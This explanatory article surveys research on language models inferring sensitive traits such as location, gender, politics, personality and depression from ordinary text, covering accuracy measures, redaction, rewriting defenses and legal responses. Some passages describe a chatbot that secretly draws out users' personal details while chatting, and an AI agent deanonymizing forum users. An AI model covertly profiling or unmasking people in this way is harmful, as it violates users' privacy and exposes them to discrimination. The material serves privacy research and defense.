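# Language models inferring sensitive traits from ordinary text, and how law should respond

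## What is a sensitive inference?

A sensitive inference is a conclusion about a specially protected fact, such as a person's health, religion, sexual orientation, precise location or criminal record, which the person never stated and which someone works out from other things the person wrote or did. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can draw such conclusions from ordinary prose. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, a study of Reddit profiles, give the example of a commenter who complains about a nasty intersection on the way to work and about always getting stuck there "waiting for a hook turn". From this OpenAI's model GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne. A hook turn is a way of turning right from the left-hand lane, and Melbourne is the city best known for it. The comment names no city. (It is also invented: to protect real users,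 the researchers printed only synthetic comments, which they modelled closely on real ones.)

A home city is not much of a secret, but it can help identify someone. Staab and colleagues point out that a handful of facts such as location, sex and date of birth are enough to single out about half of the US population. A few such guesses can therefore identify the owner of a pseudonymous account and link them to whatever else they have discussed there, such as a mental illness.

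### Stating, inferring and reciting

A model can report a fact about a writer without inferring it. If someone writes that they now have a master's degree in their pocket, a model that lists "education: master's degree" has extracted a stated fact. The boundary between extraction and inference is not sharp. In one of the synthetic comments, the writer says that watching the 1969 moon landing is their only remaining memory from being six years old, so a reader can work out their age by subtraction. A second version replaces "six years old" with "first grade", so the reader also has to know how old first-graders are. Far more inference is needed when a writer mentions childhood walks around ancient ruins, half of which are now in the British Museum, and the reader has to work out that the city is Athens.

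Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, distinguish inference from extraction. A system first extracts explicit facts from a user's messages. It then combines those facts with general knowledge to conclude something no message contains, and only this second step counts as inference. In their example, a user wants help with a sick-leave note to her manager and mentions that she woke up with a fever again and that she can still send a client some work that night. The system extracts the fact that she has a fever, and infers that she may have an ongoing health problem and may feel pressure to work while ill. An accuracy score that counts extracted facts together with inferences will tend to overstate how well a model infers.

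Inferring a trait is different from leaking memorised training data. Language models sometimes reproduce pieces of their training text word for word, including personal details. The South Korean chatbot Lee Luda gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers in this way. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) distinguishes leaks from correct inferences by their cause, though the two may feel much the same to the person concerned. A leak reproduces stored training data, while an inference relies on correlations observed in other people and requires no prior record of the individual. The remedies therefore differ. Differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise during training so that no single record leaves much trace, can limit leaks. It would not prevent the hook-turn guess, which depends on a fact about Melbourne.

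Researchers can test whether a model is inferring a trait or recalling memorised text. Staab and colleagues gave several models the openings of longer comments from their Reddit collection and compared the continuations with the real text. The models reproduced only some web addresses, a couple of well-known jokes and similar stock material. Unlike memorisation, which is limited to the training data, inference works on any text given to the model.

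Researchers have nonetheless done far more technical work on memorisation than on inference. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, sorted 1,322 papers on AI privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, and found that 48.4% dealt with leakage of training data and 5.8% with inference of personal attributes. They also distinguish inference from search. A chatbot with web access that finds the name of somebody's cat in an obscure comment is searching, because the name was already stated there.

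### Where an inference can exist

An inference can exist in four places, and finding it in one does not show whether it exists in the others. Suppose the commuter from the hook-turn example is chatting with an assistant.

1. Readable in the model's internal activity. While processing the comment, the model computes long lists of numbers, and some pattern in them may correspond to Melbourne. Researchers search for such patterns with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on those numbers.
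2. Shaping the output. The commuter asks for a weekend trip, and the assistant suggests the Great Ocean Road, with prices in Australian dollars and no explanation.
3. Stated in words. The assistant writes that the user seems to live in Melbourne.
4. Stored and passed on. The system saves "lives in Melbourne" to a file about the user, and a later conversation, an advertiser or another program picks it up.

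If a model states an inference, anyone who reads the output can see it. Detecting an inference that silently influences the output requires comparing responses to the same request with and without the cue. Only people who can run the model and look inside it can examine its internal activity, and only the company that keeps stored files can read them, unless it shows them to users. An inference may also appear in one of these places but not another. A pattern in the internal activity may not affect anything the model writes, and a model that declines to guess a user's religion may still give them different advice because of their religion.

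An assistant that keeps memories of its user can also expose sensitive traits in the messages it writes. *InferPriv* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether an assistant's routine messages leak sensitive attributes from its memories through indirect clues. It covers ten attributes, including diabetes, pregnancy and Judaism. The recipient of a message may be able to infer that the user has diabetes even if the word never appears.

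### Three kinds of restriction

Law can step in at different points, and three kinds of rule recur (the examples are simplified, and actual statutes often combine them).

- An acquisition restriction forbids obtaining certain information: an employer may not ask job applicants whether they are pregnant.
- An inference restriction forbids deriving a trait from other information, whatever happens afterwards: a shop may not calculate from its customers' purchases which of them are pregnant.
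- A use restriction forbids basing certain decisions on a trait, however it became known: an employer may not reject an applicant for being pregnant, whether she said so, a colleague gossiped or a model guessed.

Language models create problems for all of these restrictions. A ban on asking achieves little if a capable reader can infer the answer from the applicant's cover letter. The legal scholar Daniel Solove argues in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (2026) that deciding which data to classify as sensitive is nearly impossible when combinations of ordinary data reveal the same facts. An inference restriction addresses this directly, but its drafters have to decide which of the four places counts. If a pattern in a model's internal activity counts as a forbidden inference, the model might break the rule just by processing a letter. A use restriction avoids that difficulty, but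 somebody has to prove that the trait affected the decision.

Users who see inferences about themselves want different kinds of control. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences drawn from their own chat histories. Some participants wanted wrong or misleading inferences corrected or removed. Others did not mind accurate inferences but wanted to limit who else could use them, which is closer to a use restriction. Eighteen people are too few to show how common either preference is.

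### Measuring a guess

Scoring guesses requires a ground truth, an independent record of who has the trait. It also requires care with percentages. Suppose 20 people in a population of 1,000 have an illness. The base rate, meaning the share of the population with the trait, is 2%. Suppose also that a test is right for 90% of the people who are ill and 90% of those who are not.

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
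|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the test | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, which is (18 + 882) / 1,000, or 90%. Recall is the share of people with the trait whom the test flags, which is 18 out of 20, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the trait, which is only 18 out of 116, or about 16%. Most flagged people are healthy because the healthy group is so much larger that a 10% error rate within it produces 98 false positives, compared with 18 correct hits.

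Researchers often fold precision and recall into a single number called F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For this test, F1 is about 0.26. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays near the lower of the two, so good recall cannot make up for poor precision. Accuracy can be high even when a test is useless. Labeling everybody healthy would be correct 98% of the time, more often than this test, but would identify no one who is ill.

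Precision also depends on how common the condition is among the people tested. If 500 of 1,000 people are ill, the same test correctly flags 450 of them and wrongly flags 50 healthy people, so its precision is 90%. A result from a sample split evenly between people with and without a trait is therefore weak evidence of how a system would perform on the general public, where many sensitive traits are rare.

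The list can still be useful to whoever holds it. A person on it has a 15% chance of having the illness, compared with 2% otherwise, and that might be enough for an advertiser. But 98 people on the list are healthy, and *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* points out that wrong guesses expose people to unfair discrimination just as correct ones do.

### Before language models

Researchers were guessing traits from text before chatbots existed, in a field called author profiling that began by counting small words. *Automatically Categorizing Written Texts by Author Gender* (Koppel, Argamon and Shimoni, 2002) used words such as "the", "she" and "with", plus patterns of grammar, to identify the author's gender in about 80% of 566 British documents. A system trained on fiction and tested on non-fiction, or the reverse, did barely better than chance. *Automatically Profiling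 the Author of an Anonymous Text* (Argamon, Koppel and colleagues, 2009) used the posts of 19,320 bloggers and got gender right 76% of the time and age, in three bands, 78% of the time. On a separate set of student essays, it distinguished the most anxious writers from the least anxious with 66% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance.

The best-known case is the pregnancy score used by the US retailer Target. *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (The New York Times, 2012) reports that a Target statistician calculated the score for each shopper from purchases of about 25 products, including unscented lotion and mineral supplements. In the article's best-known anecdote, a father near Minneapolis complains that the store has sent his teenage daughter coupons for baby clothes, then later apologises because she turns out to be pregnant. The anecdote rests on one unnamed employee. Target told the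 newspaper that almost all of the newspaper's statements contained inaccurate information, but would not identify which. *Target didn’t figure out a teen girl was pregnant before her father did* (2020), a sceptical blog post reprinted in the AI Incident Database, adds that coupons mailed at random would also have reached some pregnant teenagers. One correct prediction is not enough to establish the score's precision or recall. In a less famous but arguably more interesting passage of the newspaper article, an unnamed executive says that some women reacted badly to the pregnancy mailings, so the company began placing lawn mowers next to the nappies to make the baby advertisements look random. If this is accurate, Target used the inference to decide what to send customers and deliberately hid that it had done so.

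*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) provides the accuracy measurements that the Target story lacks. The researchers statistically compressed the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers and fitted a regression model for each trait. Few of the useful Likes were obviously related to the trait being predicted. For example, fewer than 5% of the users whom the researchers labelled gay had liked explicitly gay pages, so the model relied on weaker but more popular signals, such as Likes for Britney Spears. The models correctly distinguished gay from heterosexual men in 88% of cases, African Americans from white Americans in 95%, and Democrats from Republicans in 85%.

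These numbers are values of AUC (area under the curve), though readers often take them for the share of people the model classified correctly, and Solove cites the last two in that sense. If you pick one gay man and one heterosexual man at random, the model gives the gay man the higher score 88% of the time. Outside the experiment, nobody gives the model such pairs. Only 4.3% of the men in the data were labeled "homosexual", so in a list of supposedly gay men drawn up from their Likes, the share who are actually gay could easily be far below 88%.

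All these projects needed people whose traits were already known, and a separate classifier for every trait. Staab and colleagues observe that a pre-trained language model needs neither. They gave GPT-4 no labelled examples, and the same model guessed location, income, age and sex from whatever the person had written.

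## How accurate are inferences from ordinary writing?

The Reddit study by Staab and colleagues started this line of research, and much of the later work uses its list of traits. The researchers sampled 520 public profiles, with 5,814 comments posted from 2012 to early 2016 in forums where people tend to talk about themselves. They read each profile and recorded what they could infer about its owner on eight traits. They then gave the comments to nine models and asked for three guesses per trait, in order of likelihood. GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' label 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time.

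| Trait | GPT-4's first guess correct | Labels scored |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 279 |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | 41 |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 165 |
| Location | 86.2% | 232 |
| Age | 78.3% | 120 |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 74 |
| Education | 67.8% | 115 |
| Income | 62.5% | 40 |

The researchers spent about 112 hours on the labelling. They estimate that a model does the same job 240 times as fast and at a hundredth of the cost.

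These percentages measure how often the model agreed with human readers. Nobody asked the Reddit users how old they were or what they earned. The researchers labelled only what they could work out from the posts, and scored only the labels they felt at least "quite certain" about. That left 1,066 labels out of a possible 4,160 (eight traits for each of 520 people), so the 85.5% covers only about a quarter of the traits, presumably the easier quarter. The method can also understate the model's accuracy, because GPT-4 got no credit for inferring something the readers had missed, and if it corrected one of their mistakes, that counted as an error. To help them label the posts, the readers could see which forum a comment came from and use a search engine for difficult cases.

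Many of the labels needed little inference. The readers rated the difficulty of each label from 1 to 5, and about three quarters of the original 1,184 labels got a 1 or a 2. The study's eight traits include private ones such as income and relationship status, but not health, sexuality or criminal record, so it provides no evidence about the traits that the law protects most strictly.

### Scores against people's own answers

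Unlike the Reddit study, *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used complete ChatGPT histories and survey answers from the users themselves. In February 2026, 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated their histories and filled in the survey. The researchers used Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to remove every message in which users declared their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnic background. They then asked the same model to guess each user's country, gender and age band from the remaining messages. This removed many of the easy cases that the Reddit study kept.

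The main score is weighted F1, the average of the categories' F1 scores weighted by category size. The last column below gives the accuracy of always guessing the largest category.

| Trait | Weighted F1 | Accuracy | Always naming the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 81% | 43% |
| Gender | 0.76 | 76% | 66% |
| Age, in four bands | 0.51 | 52% | 40% |

The researchers also trained a conventional classifier on the same users' vocabulary, style and topics. Its F1 scores were 0.52 for country, 0.64 for gender and 0.48 for age. The language model scored much higher on country but only slightly higher on age.

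The country score may overstate the model's ability. The paper's introduction describes removing place names and other named entities, but in the methods section that step is used only to count disclosures. The text may well have still included place names, as in a question about a bus route in Lagos. Brazilians also tended to write in Portuguese, which isn't used in the other three countries.

The model's errors were lopsided. It correctly identified only half of the 360 women and classified 165 of them as men, while it classified just 56 of the 697 men as women. It placed none of the 59 users over 45 in the right age band. In 113 of its about 200 mistakes on country, it answered the United States or the United Kingdom, and in roughly 60 others it placed someone from elsewhere in India. It was least accurate for Pakistanis, placing 53% correctly.

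The researchers read 600 of the short explanations that the model wrote alongside its guesses, and found that it repeatedly associated technical topics with men, technical skill with the West, fluent English with the United States, and up-to-date interests with youth. A model's written explanation may not match what drove its answer, but here the errors fit the explanations. The model could easily mistake a fifty-year-old woman in Lagos who asks about Linux in fluent English for a young American man.

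A smaller experiment gives similar figures. Yu, Símon and Wilson, in *The Neighborhood*, had volunteers spend at least five minutes on a simulated social network and then gave GPT-4o a record of what they had posted, liked and followed. The researchers produced 218 profiles and compared them with the demographic records of the recruitment platform. GPT-4o was right about gender 78% of the time and about age 43% of the time, and it tended to guess too young. (Some participants said they had deliberately filled in false details, and several were pleased that the model thought them younger.)

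Accuracy on gender was in the high seventies in two tests against people's own answers, and 98% in the Reddit study. The models, people and texts all differ, so it is hard to say exactly what causes the gap. Selection is probably a large part of it, because readers who label a person's sex only when they feel fairly sure will leave out many of the women whom a model would mistake for men.

Zaman and Garimella also asked 212 of the Indian users about more sensitive matters. From the ChatGPT histories alone, the model reached a weighted F1 of 0.71 for religion, 0.56 for monthly income and 0.52 for voting preference, the last with three options (the ruling party, the main opposition and any other party). The religion score depends heavily on who was in the group. If four fifths of the 212 were Hindu, as in India as a whole, then answering "Hindu" every time would also score 0.71. The same users'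 YouTube searches gave a better result for religion, 0.83, because people search for particular prayers and rituals. Google searches gave the best result for income, 0.62, and the ChatGPT histories gave the best result for voting preference. UNSW's *Think online ads are harmless?* (2026) reports similar inferences from material the users didn't write, the advertisements that Facebook showed to 891 Australians.

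### Political alignment

Voting preference in India was close to the limit of what the model could infer, but American party loyalty seems easier, at least with enough text. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and a much smaller open model on two groups of Republicans and Democrats: 3,511 members of Debate.org who had stated their party, and 1,992 Reddit users. The researchers labelled a Reddit user Republican if the user's comments in a large conservative forum drew more approval than disapproval, and Democratic if the same held in the main Democratic forum. They then tested the models only on the Reddit users' comments outside those two forums. To check the labels, five people judged a sample of users from their comments, and the majority's judgment matched the label 92% of the time.

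The models did only modestly well on single texts, meaning one person's side of a debate or all of a user's comments in one forum. GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. The researchers also had it rate its confidence from 1 to 5, and these ratings gave some indication of its reliability. Its F1 was around 0.5 on the texts with the lowest ratings and above 0.8 on those with the highest.

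To combine the guesses from each user's texts, they kept only those with the highest confidence ratings and took a majority vote. On Reddit comments about subjects other than politics, this raised GPT-4o's F1 from 0.606 to 0.799. On Debate.org the gain was smaller, from about 0.62 to 0.685.

Pooling a model's guesses from several texts by the same person can improve accuracy if its mistakes are independent of one another. For example, if a model is right about each of eleven texts 60% of the time, the majority of its guesses will be right 75% of the time. But one person's texts often mislead in the same direction, and then more text helps little. In the donated ChatGPT histories, accuracy on gender was 73% after the first twentieth of a user's messages and 76% after all of them, presumably because a woman whom the model takes for a man when she asks about programming keeps asking about it.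 Accuracy on country rose from 59% to 81%. A single message can reveal a user's country, and a longer history is more likely to contain such a message.

Some supposedly neutral subjects are more revealing than others. GPT-4o did almost as well on debates about religion (0.742) as on debates about politics itself (0.750), and fairly well on science and health. It did worse on sport, music, fashion and films. On Reddit, words such as "Tesla", "boomer" and "Taylor Swift" were associated with confident guesses. So were some words that both parties use equally often, such as "abortion" in the health debates, which suggests that the model was responding to what people said about abortion and not merely to their mentioning it. Debates about abortion are hardly non-political, but the models still did well when Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis after filtering out texts with openly political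 content.

These scores are harder to interpret for the general public. Everyone in the two samples was partisan enough to declare a party or to win approval in a party's forum, and about half belonged to each side. The models had only two answers to choose from, so a system built this way would assign a party even to the many Americans who support neither.

### Personality

Personality is harder to infer, and the ground truth is less certain because it is itself a questionnaire score. Most researchers use the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability.

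Accuracy depends heavily on the kind of conversation the model has to work with. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters and Cerf (2024) had people talk to a chatbot built on GPT-4 and correlated its guesses about their personalities with their questionnaire scores. The average correlation was 0.117 when the chatbot behaved like an ordinary helpful assistant and 0.443 when the researchers instructed it to draw out information relevant to personality. Squaring these correlations shows that the guesses accounted for about 1% of the variation between people in the first case and about 20% in the second. Staab and colleagues had earlier simulated a more hostile chatbot of this kind, which made friendly conversation while secretly trying to learn users' location, age and sex. It guessed right 59% of the time. But its "users" were also copies of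 GPT-4, playing characters under instructions not to reveal those facts, so real people might be more or less forthcoming.

Transcripts of real conversations have given mixed results. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three models on 555 interviews about people's recent emotional and social experiences. The researchers stress that the models had limited ability to recover participants' scores on personality questionnaires, and they urge caution about clinical use.

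Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to sort people into three classes on each trait, rather than asking a chatbot to do it. RoBERTa beat random guessing "in multiple cases", which implies that in others it did not. The abstract's best example is extraversion, where conversations about relationships and personal reflection improved accuracy by 44% relative to the baseline. If the baseline was one in three, that means 48% correct. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that accuracy reached 61% at best, and that the system did best on agreeableness and emotional stability, did poorly on conscientiousness, and improved with longer histories.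 According to the same report, the researchers consider the risk to any one person small and worry more about large-scale manipulation, such as propaganda. That seems right, because a guess this unreliable is a poor basis for judging an individual but could still improve the average response to a million tailored messages.

### What a stronger model would change

Newer models have since overtaken all the models that produced these scores. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B from 2024. Within a family of models, larger versions have clearly been more accurate. In the Reddit study, the smallest version of Llama 2 got 51% of the labels right and the largest got 66%. When Zaman and Garimella were choosing a model, they tested four on a sample of 100 users, and accuracy on country rose steadily with size, from 68% to 83%.

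Newer models do not always score better, though. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on the synthetic comments that Staab and colleagues had published. GPT-4o got 71% right, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out a year later, got 68%. A stronger model may recognise a more obscure local drink or follow a longer chain of hints, but it cannot use clues that are not in the text, and if it relies on the same stereotypes it will make the same mistakes. Zaman and Garimella add that commercial models could also score lower than open ones by refusing to answer, though few did so in the Reddit study.

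### Redaction and rewriting

The usual way to protect people in a body of text is to delete whatever identifies them. Staab and colleagues tested this by using a commercial Microsoft tool to replace every place, person, organisation, event, date, age, number and sum of money it could detect with asterisks. They then gave the remaining text to GPT-4. Its accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%, even though the text should no longer have contained any locations.

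The readers' difficulty ratings help to explain it.

| Difficulty for human readers | GPT-4 on the original text | GPT-4 after redaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Redaction works best at level 1, where the writer more or less states the fact. It also does fairly well at level 4, where readers typically had to look up a name, such as that of a local event, because names are what the tool removes. At levels 2 and 3 the evidence is spread over ordinary words, and the tool leaves ordinary words alone. The comment about waiting for a hook turn contains nothing that it would recognise as a place. (The last row means little. Its percentages correspond to nine and eight right answers out of 13.)

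A different kind of filter had removed whole messages from the donated ChatGPT histories, but the model could still infer a good deal from the rest. Zaman and Garimella conclude that companies and researchers with chat logs should not assume that scrubbed logs are safe to share.

Newer tools rewrite the text instead of blanking out parts of it. One example is TRACE, built by Yan and colleagues. In each round, one model picks out the words that most affect its inference about a particular trait. Another lists the steps by which a reader might infer that trait, then edits the text to block the inference. On the synthetic comments, this cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 71% to about 27%. In earlier tests on the same comments, Microsoft's redaction tool had only reduced GPT-4's accuracy to 56%.

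Much of the improvement seems to come from using a capable model to do the rewriting. With GPT-3.5 as the editor, TRACE scored 28% and an earlier rewriting method scored 39% (lower is better). With GPT-4o as the editor, they scored about the same, at 27% and 26% respectively. On a second set of synthetic profiles, TRACE had a clearer lead, with 34% against 42%.

Some traits are much easier to hide than others. Against an older Llama model, TRACE reduced accuracy on location from 74% to 7% and on place of birth from 84% to 15%. Accuracy on gender fell only from 79% to 53%, but random guessing between two options would be right about half the time. Accuracy on income fell only from 51% to 41%. These tests used invented comments and one trait at a time, while people's real posting histories are longer and messier. Someone who uses GPT-4o to disguise a message also has to send OpenAI the original.

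People could instead watch what they write, but they often fail to recognize which details reveal a trait. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 American adults four short synthetic comments each and asked which of the eight traits from the Reddit study a model could infer. Each comment revealed exactly one. Participants identified the right trait 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers, and one in seven missed all four. They were reasonably good at spotting clues to location and relationship status, but noticed clues to occupation only 21% of the time.

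The researchers then revealed the trait and asked the participants to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it. Only 28% of the rewrites succeeded. ChatGPT, with the same simple instructions, succeeded half the time. Rescriber, a tool for removing personal details from messages to chatbots, succeeded 24% of the time when it substituted placeholders and 12% when it substituted vaguer words, and that leaves out the comments in which it found nothing to remove. (Its designers built it to catch stated details, so this was a hard test for it.)

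Rewrites that fail to hide a trait tend to leave the clue in place. One comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of the Munich Residenz, a former royal palace. ChatGPT replaced the name with "a famous palace" but kept the monarch and the halls, and the model still guessed Munich. A participant changed the palace to a local ghost spot and the monarch to a man, which prevented the inference. Most people paraphrased, which changes the wording but keeps the clue. Wang and colleagues examined 124 rewrites closely and found that paraphrasing worked 37% of the time, compared with 67% for generalising and 71% for adding ambiguity. They had chosen the 124 to include roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, so the figures are useful for ranking the strategies but overstate how often each one works.

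### From traits to names

Inferred traits can be combined to identify a person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and had an AI agent with web access try to identify them. It correctly named 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right, at a cost of one to four dollars per person. The researchers point out that these users were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous users would be, since people who link an account to their real name are making little effort to stay anonymous. For ethical reasons, they did not test the agent on Hacker News users who were actually anonymous, but they did test it on partly redacted interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published.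 Among 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, it apparently identified nine and got two wrong, though the researchers had to judge the matches by hand and cannot be sure of them. They also estimate that an automated search through a million candidates would find about 35% of its targets, with 90% of its matches correct. This estimate extrapolates from pools of at most 10,000 candidates and assumes that every target is in the pool.

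## Can models infer health, sexuality and criminal history?

The Reddit study left out health, sexual orientation and criminal record, so the evidence on these traits comes from other studies. The quality of that evidence depends mostly on how the researchers knew who had the trait. For illness, the most reliable evidence of who has it is a clinician's diagnosis, followed by a validated questionnaire, a person's own public statement ("I have bipolar disorder"), and membership of a forum about the illness. Some studies use invented people, whose traits the researchers chose.

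Research on social media often relies on weak labels. *Large Language Models in Mental Health* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 92 studies and lists the usual ways of labelling posts: clinicians read and grade them, researchers look for users who say they are ill, or a language model labels them. But a clinician who grades a post has not examined its author, so a model that agrees with the clinician has only matched another reader's judgement. People who announce a diagnosis online probably write about it elsewhere too, and in a depression forum the topic itself reveals the label. *DepressLLM* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that the comparison group is also a problem, because researchers often assume that users who never mention an illness are healthy.

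### Depression

Most of the better evidence is about depression, because a short questionnaire can measure it. The Patient Health Questionnaire covers recent symptoms such as fatigue and feelings of worthlessness. The nine-question version (PHQ-9) is scored from 0 to 27, and an eight-question version (PHQ-8) leaves out the question about suicidal thoughts. A score of 10 or more usually counts as at least moderate depression, though it is not a diagnosis.

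The closest thing to a test on everyday writing is *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026), which collected ChatGPT histories from 766 people in the US, the UK and Canada who also filled in the PHQ-8 depression questionnaire. The 195 people who scored 10 or more used ChatGPT somewhat differently. On average, 5.7% of their conversations were about mental health, compared with 3.1% for the other participants, and they used it more between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m.

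These differences were of little use for picking out individuals. The best classifier had an AUC of 0.591, on the same measure used in the study of Facebook Likes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At its default setting, it had a precision of 34% and a recall of 49%, which works out to about 280 people flagged, of whom about 95 had scored 10 or more. Picking people at random would have given a precision of 25%.

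This classifier only counted words by category, such as pronouns and words about anxiety. A language model that read the conversations might do much better, but the researchers did not try one.

Moon and colleagues did use language models, on texts with much more emotional content. Their 3,699 participants recorded themselves describing happy and distressing memories and filled in the PHQ-9. The researchers transcribed the recordings, trained several models on 80% of the transcripts and tested them on the other 740. The model built on GPT-4.1 reached an AUC of 0.789 for identifying people who scored 5 or more, which includes those with mild symptoms, and 0.835 at the usual cutoff of 10. GPT-4.5 with no special training reached 0.716 and 0.749, respectively.

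The subject of the memory mattered a lot. At the lower cutoff, GPT-4.1 without special training scored 0.668 on distressing memories and only 0.574 on happy ones. If a model can barely detect depression in an account of a happy memory, it will probably also struggle with routine work emails.

In clinical interviews, by contrast, people often describe their symptoms outright. The fine-tuned model reached 0.880 at the cutoff of 10 on a public collection of 189 such interviews, in which participants mention things like "difficulty sleeping". Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, cite an earlier analysis showing that many models tested on this collection got their accuracy from the interviewer's scripted questions, not from the participants' answers.

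Tieleman and colleagues work for Slingshot AI, the company behind a mental health chatbot called Ash, and want to monitor users' depression without questionnaires. They trained a model on users' first week of conversations and tested it on 422 other users, where it had an AUC of 0.88. Its precision was 91%, but about 82% of the users in the study scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, and calling every test user depressed would have given a precision of 80%. The model also tended to overestimate symptoms in people who had few. Of the 29 test users with minimal symptoms, it put one in the right band, 18 in the band for mild depression and ten in higher bands.

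The same model would be much less precise among ordinary users. It flagged 92% of the people above the cutoff and 36% of those below it. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, a quarter of the ChatGPT users were above the cutoff. If the model's rates held for them, fewer than half of the people it flagged would be depressed. In practice the rates would probably be worse, since ordinary users talk less about their moods.

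| Text | People tested | AUC at a cutoff of 10 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT histories, by kinds of words | 766 | 0.591 | Sehgal and colleagues |
| Spoken memories, GPT-4.5 without special training | 740 | 0.749 | Moon and colleagues |
| Spoken memories, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 | 740 | 0.835 | Moon and colleagues |
| Clinical interviews, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 | 189 | 0.880 | Moon and colleagues |
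| Mental health chatbot, fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 | 422 | 0.88 | Tieleman and colleagues |

The scores rise as people talk more about how they feel, but the methods and the people also differ from row to row, so the table does not isolate the effect of the text.

*Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, a systematic review, reports that a fine-tuned model classified the writers of personal diaries as depressed or not with 90% accuracy. Tieleman and colleagues add that the diaries came from 91 users of a mental health app and that the model found only 62% of the depressed writers.

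Fewer of these studies use actual diagnoses. *AI-Powered Early Diagnosis of Mental Health Disorders from Real-World Clinical Conversations* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) used 553 interviews with American adults whom the researchers had also assessed with a structured clinical interview, a standard method of diagnosis. The interviewers asked participants to describe the previous day, a recent difficulty and how they coped with it, another unpleasant event, and something good. Many of the participants were also in studies of stressful or traumatic events. The models detected depressive episodes, anxiety disorders and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) with over 80% accuracy, reaching 89% for PTSD. How good these results are depends on how many participants had each disorder, because answering "no" every time can also score well when few do.

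Studies with invented people give the most alarming figures. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) took 240 profiles from a US health survey and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play each person in a chat about their mental health. A separate model then tried to infer 21 facts about each person from the chat. When it made a guess, its first answer was right 76.5% of the time, and 239 of the 240 chats exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health. The researchers checked that the invented chats disclosed about as much as real counselling sessions do, but that does not show that real people leave the same clues. Claude had been given the profile, and it may have expressed depression in ways that another model could easily recognise.

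### Physical illness, pregnancy and dementia

The best evidence on physical illness predates today's chatbots. *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* (Merchant, Asch and colleagues, 2019) linked the Facebook posts of 999 consenting patients at an urban US health system to their medical records. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of 21 groups of conditions, using common words, word pairs and topics. All 21 did better than chance. The AUC was 0.74 for diabetes, compared with 0.64 when body-mass index was used to predict diabetes in the same patients. It was 0.64 for depression and 0.58 for psychoses.

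Some of the clues had no obvious connection to the disease. The quarter of patients who most often used words like "god", "family" and "pray" were 15 times as likely to have diabetes as the quarter who used them least. Only 49 patients had diabetes, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about three upwards. The researchers say the link may be specific to their patients, 71% of whom were Black and 76% female. A classifier that relied on it for other groups might label religious people diabetic.

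Pregnancy was the easiest of these conditions to predict, with an AUC of 0.79 among women. More than 40% of the women had a pregnancy-related diagnosis somewhere in their records, and the posts went back as far as five years, so the classifier may often have been identifying mothers who wrote about their children. Predicting these diagnoses is different from the early detection in the Target story.

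Facebook posts also contain some information about when people are ill. According to *Variability in Language used on Social Media prior to Hospital Visits*, a classifier could distinguish patients' posts before a hospital admission from their posts at other times with an AUC of 0.70. For posts before an emergency visit, the AUC was 0.64.

Research on inferring dementia from language goes back further. *Cognitive Writing Process Characteristics in Alzheimer’s Disease* describes the Nun Study, in which declining density of ideas in people's language was strongly related to later dementia. It also describes research that traced the decline in the novels of Iris Murdoch, who had Alzheimer's disease. Most people leave no written record as good as a novelist's collected works.

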